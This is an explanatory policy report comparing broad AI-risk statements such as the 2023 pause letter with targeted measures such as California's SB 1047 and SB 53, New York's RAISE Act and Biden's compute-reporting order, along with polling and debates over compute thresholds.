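# Broad statements and targeted bills in AI risk advocacy: what each produced, 2023 to 2026

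## What counts as a broad statement, a targeted bill and a lasting result

Since 2023, people who fear severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI) have asked governments to act in two main ways. Some have signed public texts, such as the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in the largest training runs. Others have drafted bills that give a few companies a few enforceable duties, such as SB 53, which became California law in September 2025. Both groups worry mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The harms they fear include AI-assisted biological weapons, large cyberattacks and systems that escape their developers' control. Advocates disagree about which approach achieves more.

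A broad statement is a public text with many signatures that names a danger or a large goal but contains no wording a legislature could enact. A targeted bill is a legislative text that places a short list of defined duties on a defined group of companies. Some measures fit neither description. The European Union's AI Act is binding law but goes well beyond a short list of duties for a few firms, and a presidential order is not legislation.

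### Reach and specificity

The words "sweeping" and "narrow" mix two separate scales, reach and specificity. Reach is how much a request would change what AI companies may do, from making them publish a document to making them stop development. Specificity is how close the request is to text that could be enacted, with definitions, duties, an enforcer and penalties. Three examples show that a request's reach does not determine its specificity.

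The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), drew 31,810 signatures. It asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model at the time, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. This would have reached far into the labs' business, but a legislator who wanted to act on it would have had to supply a measure of "more powerful", an agency to check compliance and a penalty. The letter also calls for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for AI-caused harm, which are all topics for bills. The Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the call as specific and aimed at a very small pool of actors. The call was specific about its target, but it lacked the other details a statute needs.

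The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gives fifteen definitions before the first duty. The bill would have required developers to prepare for a full shutdown before training a large model, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Its reach was moderate because it could have kept a particular model off the market, but companies that took the precautions could have kept training larger ones.

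The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines its terms just as carefully but requires much less. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents to the state. Legislative staff noted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Such a law is a transparency law, meaning that it makes developers publish and report but does not set the level of safety they must reach.

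| Request | Main demand | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Reach | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | None named | None | Great | Little |
| SB 1047 | Take precautions before training; withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Attorney General | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | Moderate | High |
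| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Small | High |

The pause letter and SB 53 differ greatly on both scales, so we cannot tell which scale mattered by comparing those two alone. SB 1047 is useful because it was as specific as SB 53 and still failed, which means a lack of enactable wording did not cause its failure.

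Other combinations of specificity and reach are possible. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. It had little specificity and almost no reach, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it without committing to any change. A drafter could also write a moratorium with definitions and penalties, which would be both specific and wide in reach.

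In *Toward a Federal Framework*, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compare nine sets of frontier AI rules, six of them state bills. They conclude that the heaviest approaches failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. All six bills are specific, so this finding is about how far a bill reaches, not how specific it is. It also rests on few cases. When they wrote, SB 1047 was the only one of the six bills that had failed outright, three had become law or won approval, and two were pending.

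Specificity is also partly a matter of opinion. New York's frontier-model bill, the RAISE Act, had a compute threshold, a list of duties and fines when it reached Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025, but she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). The changes she negotiated tightened the wording and also removed a ban on releasing unsafe models, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). A politician who asks for a more specific bill may therefore also want one that does less.

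### The compute threshold

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers, and most US drafters have used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. Computation is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The usual US threshold is 10^26 FLOPs, a one followed by 26 zeros. This is the total number of operations used in training, though the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mistakenly described it as operations per second.

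SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of exactly that size would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs would take longer because they achieve only part of the theoretical capacity. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, said in a California Legislature analysis of SB 53 that companies at this level spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

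In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) put the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence. By May 2026, CSIS reported, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25, the European Union's threshold, and 10^26. These are estimates by an outside group, and the true number above 10^26 was probably higher.

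CSIS traces the US figure to an executive order that President Joe Biden issued in 2023. A developer can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do, but the count is only a proxy for danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognized that better methods might make a 10^25 model capable of great harm, and that 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. It includes computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

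### How laws begin and end

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. An executive order is a directive from a president or governor, and it is quicker to make than a statute but easier to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that a president's order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A valid order has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president undoes it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. A president needs Congress or the courts to undo a statute, but can revoke an earlier president's order by issuing a new one, as Barack Obama did with an order of George W. Bush within days of taking office in January 2009.

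A governor can veto a bill that both houses have passed. California's legislature can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it very rarely does, so in practice supporters of a vetoed bill have to introduce a new one.

In New York, the governor can also sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass a second bill, a "chapter amendment", that changes the first. This practice matters for the RAISE Act. Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government, gives an invented example in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023). Legislators vote to cut a limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000, and the governor signs in exchange for a promise to raise it to $12,000 the next session. Until the second bill becomes law, the limit is $2,000. The two sides negotiate in private and, as far as Reinvent Albany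 knows, have only a handshake agreement, though the group knew of no case in which the promised amendment had failed.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on these terms on 19 December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces her signing memo, in which she says she signed "on the basis of this agreement". She signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), so the December text is out of date.

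Preemption occurs when federal law, which the US Constitution makes supreme, overrides state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation contains explicit preemptive language, from implied preemption, where it does not. States can also preempt city rules, as SB 53 does for local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws but did not itself cancel any.

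### Enacted, diluted, durable, and backlash

A request is enacted when its text becomes binding law, and the proof is the official text with its date. Passing both houses is not enough, because a bill can still be vetoed, as SB 1047 was. An enacted law may also not require compliance yet. The RAISE Act, for example, takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

Dilution is the removal or weakening of duties, penalties or coverage between a proposal's first text and its amended or final form. Showing it requires two versions of the same proposal and preferably an official account of why they differ. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection provided such an account for SB 53, listing changes made "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, legislators dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The larger reduction from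 SB 1047 to SB 53 does not count as dilution, because SB 53 was a new proposal.

How a result is judged can depend on the baseline. New York's final law is weaker than the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 but stronger than Hochul's opening offer, which would have given companies 15 days to report a serious incident. Legislators got that down to 72 hours, as City & State reported.

Backlash is organised opposition that a proposal provokes and that goes beyond defeating it, such as a campaign to bar similar laws. A trade association lobbying against a bill is ordinary politics. Evidence of backlash has to include both the wider campaign and a link to the proposal, such as organisers who name the bill as their reason. The link is harder to show. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but states had by then introduced AI bills on many subjects, so it would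 be a mistake to attribute the whole effort to one frontier-model bill.

A durable law is a binding rule that is still in force and has survived at least one serious attempt to repeal, override or weaken it. A law that has faced no such attempt is untested. An attempt counts as evidence only if it has a date and a known outcome, which excludes attempts still under way.

Laws this young can only provisionally be called lasting results. By early December 2026, a little over fourteen months had passed since SB 53 was signed, and the RAISE Act could not qualify at all because it was not yet in force. Congress dropped the ten-year moratorium before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, so the law cannot be credited with surviving it. Later threats were still unresolved. CSIS describes the litigation task force that Trump's order created to challenge state laws, and a bipartisan draft bill from June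 2026 that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

### The problem of attribution

SB 53 became law thirty months after the pause letter, but this sequence does not show that the letter helped. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had drawn the attention of both the signatories and the legislators to AI, and both groups may have been reacting to it.

Some of the same people and groups also supported both broad statements and targeted bills. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, signed the extinction-risk statement, backed SB 1047, and after the veto chaired a working group on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, is a registered supporter of SB 53. CSIS calls this "coevolution", meaning that the various rules grew alike because overlapping groups of companies, academics and campaigners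 worked on all of them between 2023 and 2025. If that is right, there may often be no clear answer to which text caused which law.

A lawmaker citing the letter would still be useful evidence. The June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 quotes the pause letter at length, along with the extinction-risk statement, and opens with a third letter, in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for a right to warn the public. So the letters reached the people who handled the bill and gave them arguments, but did not necessarily change anyone's mind. The employees' letter could not have affected the state senate's 32 to 1 vote for SB 1047, because it came out in June 2024, after the vote. The 2025 analysis of SB 53 cites the extinction-risk statement but not the pause letter, perhaps because the letter was no longer useful or because the writer needed only one citation.

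Matching text is firmer evidence. City & State reported that Hochul's opening proposal was "nearly verbatim" to SB 53, which leaves little doubt about where her wording came from. But this test favours bills, because a letter with no legal wording has no text to match, even if it persuaded a legislator. A researcher who relied on matching text alone would miss that influence.

The closest thing to an experiment is Wiener's two attempts with the same legislature and governor. SB 1047 was vetoed, and SB 53, which had much less reach, became law. Anthropic's letter of support for SB 53 is direct testimony that the difference in reach mattered to at least one company, since it contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. But reach wasn't the only change. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 partly on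 their report. Without SB 1047 there might have been no report, so that bill may be one of the causes of SB 53.

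## The open letters of 2023

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public about a week later, after someone shared it on social media ahead of schedule. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote it with advice from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The Institute is a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatures on 29 March, and the Institute claimed more than 20,000 by mid-April, nearly two-thirds of the eventual total. The early lists contained some false names. The Institute blamed malicious additions and vouched only for the signatories at the top.

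### What the two texts asked for

The pause letter called for a six-month halt that outsiders could verify and that included every key developer. A government moratorium was the fallback. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

The requests to policymakers come later in the letter and have no six-month limit. Besides regulators, compute tracking and liability rules, the Future of Life Institute asked for watermarks on AI-generated material, a system of audits and certification, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

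Three weeks after the letter's date, the Institute expanded this list into a policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). It recommended that governments make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment, and that chip firmware alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Accredited third parties would have to certify high-risk systems before release. Developers of general-purpose AI would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove them careless. The Institute also called for national AI agencies, measures against leaks of models, more research funding and standards for AI-generated content. The paper sets no number for "large amounts" of computing power and no fines, so legislators would still have had to work out those details. But the Institute plainly saw a broad letter and detailed policy as compatible.

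The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The single-sentence statement ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By contrast, it proposes no policy and names no government, company or deadline. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it had more than 350 signatures on the first day. The Center verified the signatures by email or personal contact.

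The Center wanted to make it easier to discuss the most severe risks and to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously, so that those who worried privately would learn that others did too. For that purpose, the list of names mattered more than the wording. Besides Bengio and the heads of the three leading labs, it included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress. Lieu's signature is poor evidence that the statement changed a legislator's mind, because the Institute's April paper already mentions his bill to create an AI commission.

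### What followed

No pause took place, and no legislature has since enacted one. On the day the Center's statement came out, the Future of Life Institute complained in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". In September the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, said in the Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that there had been a lot of talk and many photo opportunities but no new laws.

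The Institute was more positive in the same article, saying that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It listed later events, including a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These events vary widely in how they are connected to the letter. A link is documented if the people who acted cited the letter, and plausible if the letter's signatories or ideas appear in a decision that other causes could explain. Otherwise, the event only came after the letter.

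The best documented response came from twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act. On 17 April 2023, they published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They agreed with the letter's "core message" that powerful AI needed political attention, but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not endorse the pause. They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to convene a global summit. Fox News reported that one of the twelve, Dragoș Tudorache, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist".

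The letter therefore had a documented effect on what these politicians said in public, but its effect on the AI Act is only plausible. The twelve members attributed their change of mind to the arrival of powerful AI and its rapid improvement, and they might have added rules for general-purpose models without the letter.

The US Senate hearings came after the open letter but were not clearly a result of it. In May 2023 a Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter. But senators had an obvious reason to question Altman, whose company had released ChatGPT six months earlier, and Marcus was a well-known critic of the technology before he signed.

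*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) gives a detailed history of events in Britain. In March 2023 the government held that specific rules for foundation models would be premature. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, then cited the pause letter in a data protection debate and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, discussed existential risk and suggested that Britain could lead a summit. Sunak announced one in June, and it took place at Bletchley Park in November.

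The letters plausibly helped bring about the summit, but it could have happened without them. A House of Lords committee had proposed a global AI summit in London in 2018. The chief executives almost certainly met Sunak before the Center's statement came out, since the meeting was in the same month and the statement was released on the 30th. The statement may have made it easier for Sunak to go ahead, but it is more likely that both the statement and the summit grew out of concerns the company heads were already raising in private.

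Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, led the British taskforce that became the first AI safety institute. The government set aside £100 million for the taskforce in spring 2023 to build national capability in foundation models and spread their use. In June it turned the taskforce towards safety and put Hogarth in charge. He had also argued independently that governments could slow the race to build ever more capable AI, so his signature may have played no part in his appointment. At the time of the summit the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and the United States set up a counterpart.

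Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of frontier AI. Governments and developers also agreed to cooperate on testing, and more summits followed. None of this was close to a moratorium, and Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers made voluntary commitments to adopt safety frameworks. A duty to publish such a framework later became the core of SB 53, so the letters may have contributed indirectly to that law. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written frameworks before Seoul, and a drafter could have taken the idea directly from those documents.

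*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) makes the bolder claim that the experts' warnings "triggered rapid political action", citing President Biden's executive order of October 2023, Bletchley and the safety institutes. The evidence it offers is the order of events, and two of its seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute. Three of the seven had also worked on *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025), which applied a stricter test to the claim that talk of existential risk had driven up investment in AI. It argued that there was no evidence for this, because ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the talk and the investment. The same argument weakens the claim that the letters triggered political action.

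### Public opinion

In an April 2023 poll of Americans by Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, 51% supported a pause. In its June poll, 59% agreed with the Center's statement on extinction. The researchers warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support any particular policy.

| Poll | US adults | What respondents judged | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 | A pause on some kinds of AI research | 51% | 25% |
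| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 | The extinction statement: agree or disagree | 59% | 26% |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 | The extinction statement: support or oppose | 58% | 22% |

Both polls used Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to answer surveys. These volunteers are not a cross-section of the country, so the researchers modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and used the model to estimate the views of all US adults. This corrects for those traits but not for other ways in which the volunteers may differ from other US adults.

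The wording of the question also affected the level of support, though not enough to reverse the result. The pollster YouGov had found 58% to 61% in favour of a pause across three versions of its question. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, and got a lower figure. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey of 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025, 67% favoured a pause and 16% opposed it. Verasight asked about a pause on systems able to outperform humans at most tasks, lasting until stronger regulations were in place, so the higher figure does not by itself show that opinion had changed.

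Support for a pause did not mean that people were very worried about AI. In April 2023, 4% of Americans picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. According to the June report, the share who worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life was 71% in April and 68% in June, although the Center's statement had made news just before the second poll. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) summarises a follow-up study of people who disagreed with the statement. In that study, 36% thought other problems were more important, often climate change, and another 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

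Extinction also seems to be a poor theme for getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a similar result from a British trial with 3,467 adults, run by the research group Social Change Lab in March 2026. People who had read about extinction were less willing to act than people who had read about other AI harms. These findings concern mass campaigning, which was not the main purpose of either 2023 text, and both texts relied on the standing of their signatories.

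### The distraction objection

Some of the pause letter's angriest critics were researchers whose work it cited. Its first reference is to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Four of that paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects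 on society, says in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that a focus on long-term risks distracts from the regulation and enforcement needed now.

The Future of Life Institute answered that the two concerns "are not mutually exclusive" and pointed to its support for the AI Act and for action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, likewise said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that governments should confront immediate risks and the risk of extinction together. These are reasonable replies to the charge of indifference, but two compatible concerns can still compete for a legislator's time.

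Experiments can test part of the objection. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the reading groups saw similar prose. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

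Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction came from the second, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, there was a small difference in the other direction that could easily have been chance. Participants in that experiment also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

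These results count against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias or misinformation. They do not show how a ministry or a foundation with a fixed budget would respond. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. Civil-society groups worried about this effect in March 2024, when they asked the new US safety institute not to let emerging concerns overshadow well-known harms, in a letter described in Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024).

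The British case gives little support to the objection as far as funding is concerned, because the £100 million that went to safety testing had been intended for developing and adopting AI, not for work on discrimination. Biden's order covered discrimination, privacy and workers' interests as well as frontier models. Neither example rules out a loss of attention that didn't show up in a budget or an order.

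### Company interests and enforcement

Other critics suspected that talk of extinction served the companies. Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets executives dominate the discussion. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), a same-day response to the Center's statement, argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

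This suspicion fits the Center's statement better than the pause letter. The statement committed the company heads to nothing, while a pause would have delayed the leading labs and cost them money. The Institute's proposals for strict liability and compulsory certification did not obviously benefit industry either. But the pause letter also had backers with interests of their own, since Elon Musk signed it and the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Institute. Swoboda and colleagues reply that many academics and others without a commercial stake signed the Center's statement. Their signatures show that companies did not invent the concern, though companies may still have gained from the publicity.

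A more practical complaint was that nobody could enforce a pause. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Institute suggested measuring this by the amount of computation in a training run, which is roughly what US legislators later did. It said only that six months was too short for rivals who ignored the pause to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues take up the problem of rivals for a larger proposal, a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically relevant field. In their model two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, which costs both states C. A state does best to pause, if its rival also pauses, when

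C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and does best to pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

W is the winner's advantage, which equals 1 if the winner takes everything. P is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. B measures the speed gained by racing and equals 0.15 divided by σ, the uncertainty about the technology. For two evenly matched states (P = 0.5) with W = 1 and σ = 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.76 and 2.16. So if each state thinks that losing control would be as bad as a safe victory would be good (C = 1), both will keep to a joint pause if they trust each other, but either will race if it expects the other to.

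The model is a response to the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. Its assumptions favor pausing, because a state that pauses can still win the race later, with no risk of losing control. It also leaves out verification, so it doesn't show how either state would know that the other had stopped.

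## Compute reporting by executive order

Anyone checking compliance with a limit on AI training has to know who is training the largest models and on which machines. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required US companies to report both to the government. This went much less far than a pause, because the government gained no power to stop a training run or block a release. The order, which lasted less than fifteen months, was about as specific as a bill, with numerical thresholds, a list of disclosures and a 90-day deadline.

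### The legal power and the duty

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, in effect treating AI developers as part of the defence industry. The Act, passed during the Korean War, gives presidents powers over industries that matter to national defence. One provision lets the president demand information and reports from any person to carry out the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the military.

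The executive order required reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A company can't easily tell whether an unfinished model will fit that description, so the order also set thresholds based on computation, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own.

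Developers had to report their training plans and the security around them, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government issued guidance on testing, this covered any tests "that the company has conducted" on matters such as biological weapons and self-replication, so a company that had run none had no results to report. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Another provision, under a different law, required the Commerce Department to propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

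| Covered activity | Order, October 2023 | Commerce's proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Training mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Holding a computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second at one site, with links of over 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links of over 300 gigabits per second; no single-site condition |

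### A worked example

Suppose a company plans to train a general model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Engineers usually estimate six operations per parameter per token, made up of three steps that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The total is

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

so the company has to report. The answer depends on how one counts. Commerce's proposed rule stated that a combined multiply-and-add step is two operations. A company that counted it as one would get 6 × 10^25 and conclude that it owed no report.

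If the company uses 50,000 chips, each with a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations per second, its cluster has a capacity of 5 × 10^19 operations per second, half the threshold for reporting a cluster. The company must report the model but not the cluster. At 40% of theoretical speed, the training run would take about 69 days.

The order's threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of mostly genetic data would take only 1.2 × 10^23 operations, but the order would still cover it.

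### The Commerce rule and its critics

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. So the government collected some information, but the Defense Production Act generally forbids it to publish the answers.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed routine reporting in a Federal Register notice, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Companies would email the bureau every quarter about covered activities planned for the next six months. The company in the example would have to give notice by 15 April if it planned to start training in August. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last covered activity, it would have to confirm for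 seven quarters that it had nothing new to report.

The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and fifteen companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It justified the questions on the grounds that arms manufacturers would build these models into their products, so officials needed to know whether the models were reliable and whether thieves could steal them or adversaries misuse them. This argument linked safety testing to a defence statute, but opponents could say that it applied the statute too broadly.

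The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, asked the bureau to withdraw the rule. It argued that AI was not an emergency and that using the Act this way abused emergency powers. It also warned that the rule would deter innovation and put trade secrets at risk.

Business groups were milder in their criticism. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) did not dispute the legal power to require reports, but wanted annual reports instead of quarterly ones, clearer instructions and protection from freedom-of-information requests. It also thought the estimate of 5,000 hours was too low, and took it to mean at most 333 hours per company. That is the average if all fifteen companies report, and it would be higher if fewer did. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, supported the aims of Biden's order but had concerns about quarterly reporting. CCIA (2024), which represents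 computer and communications firms, found the definition of a training run unclear and asked for a list of exempt activities.

*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommended adding a voluntary channel through which company staff and outsiders could also report. This would have given the bureau a way to check what companies told it.

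The entry for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as unfinished in November 2024, and no final version seems to have followed. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Why a modest duty did not last

The simplest explanation is that the reporting duty rested on an executive order, which Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal and could revoke alone. A statute would have been harder to undo, but it is far from clear that Congress would have passed one in 2023, so Biden may not have had that choice.

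The objection to the order's legal basis probably mattered less. No court struck down the reporting requirement, and the new administration could still use the Defense Production Act. But the objection made it easier to present a requirement for at most fifteen companies as an abuse of power, and it might have become the basis of a lawsuit if Commerce had finished the rule.

The duty was also part of a much larger order. Biden called it the "most sweeping actions ever taken" to protect Americans from AI's potential risks, as quoted in a paper on section 4.2 from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Trump revoked it, along with many of Biden's other orders, in an order titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The narrow duty therefore ended with the broader order, and there is no way to know whether Trump would have kept the duty if it had stood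 alone.

Commerce was also slow, taking more than ten months to propose a rule, which left about four months before the change of president. A finished rule would normally have taken longer to undo than an order, though perhaps not much longer. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded another Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule on exports of chips and model weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that even the Act itself has always needed periodic renewal, and that Congress had most recently extended it to 30 September 2026.

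### The threshold that survived

California legislators copied the order's 10^26 figure and its figure for clusters into SB 1047, then kept the 10^26 figure in SB 53, so it remained in use after the order ended. The AI Diffusion Rule also restricted exports of model weights above a compute threshold, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

The case for such thresholds is mostly practical. A Tech Policy Press article on the 2026 federal framework points out that computation can be measured, is known before training and depends on expensive hardware. Developers can therefore work out their obligations in advance, and regulators can ignore most developers, who fall below the threshold.

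Critics object that computation is a poor measure of danger. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, argued for the Center for Data Innovation that thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. Tech Policy Press lists several ways to get around the thresholds. A company can plan a training run to finish just below the threshold. Better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation. If the company in the example halved its computation without loss of quality, it would need 6 × 10^25 operations and would no longer have to report. Developers can also make a finished model much more capable with a little further training.

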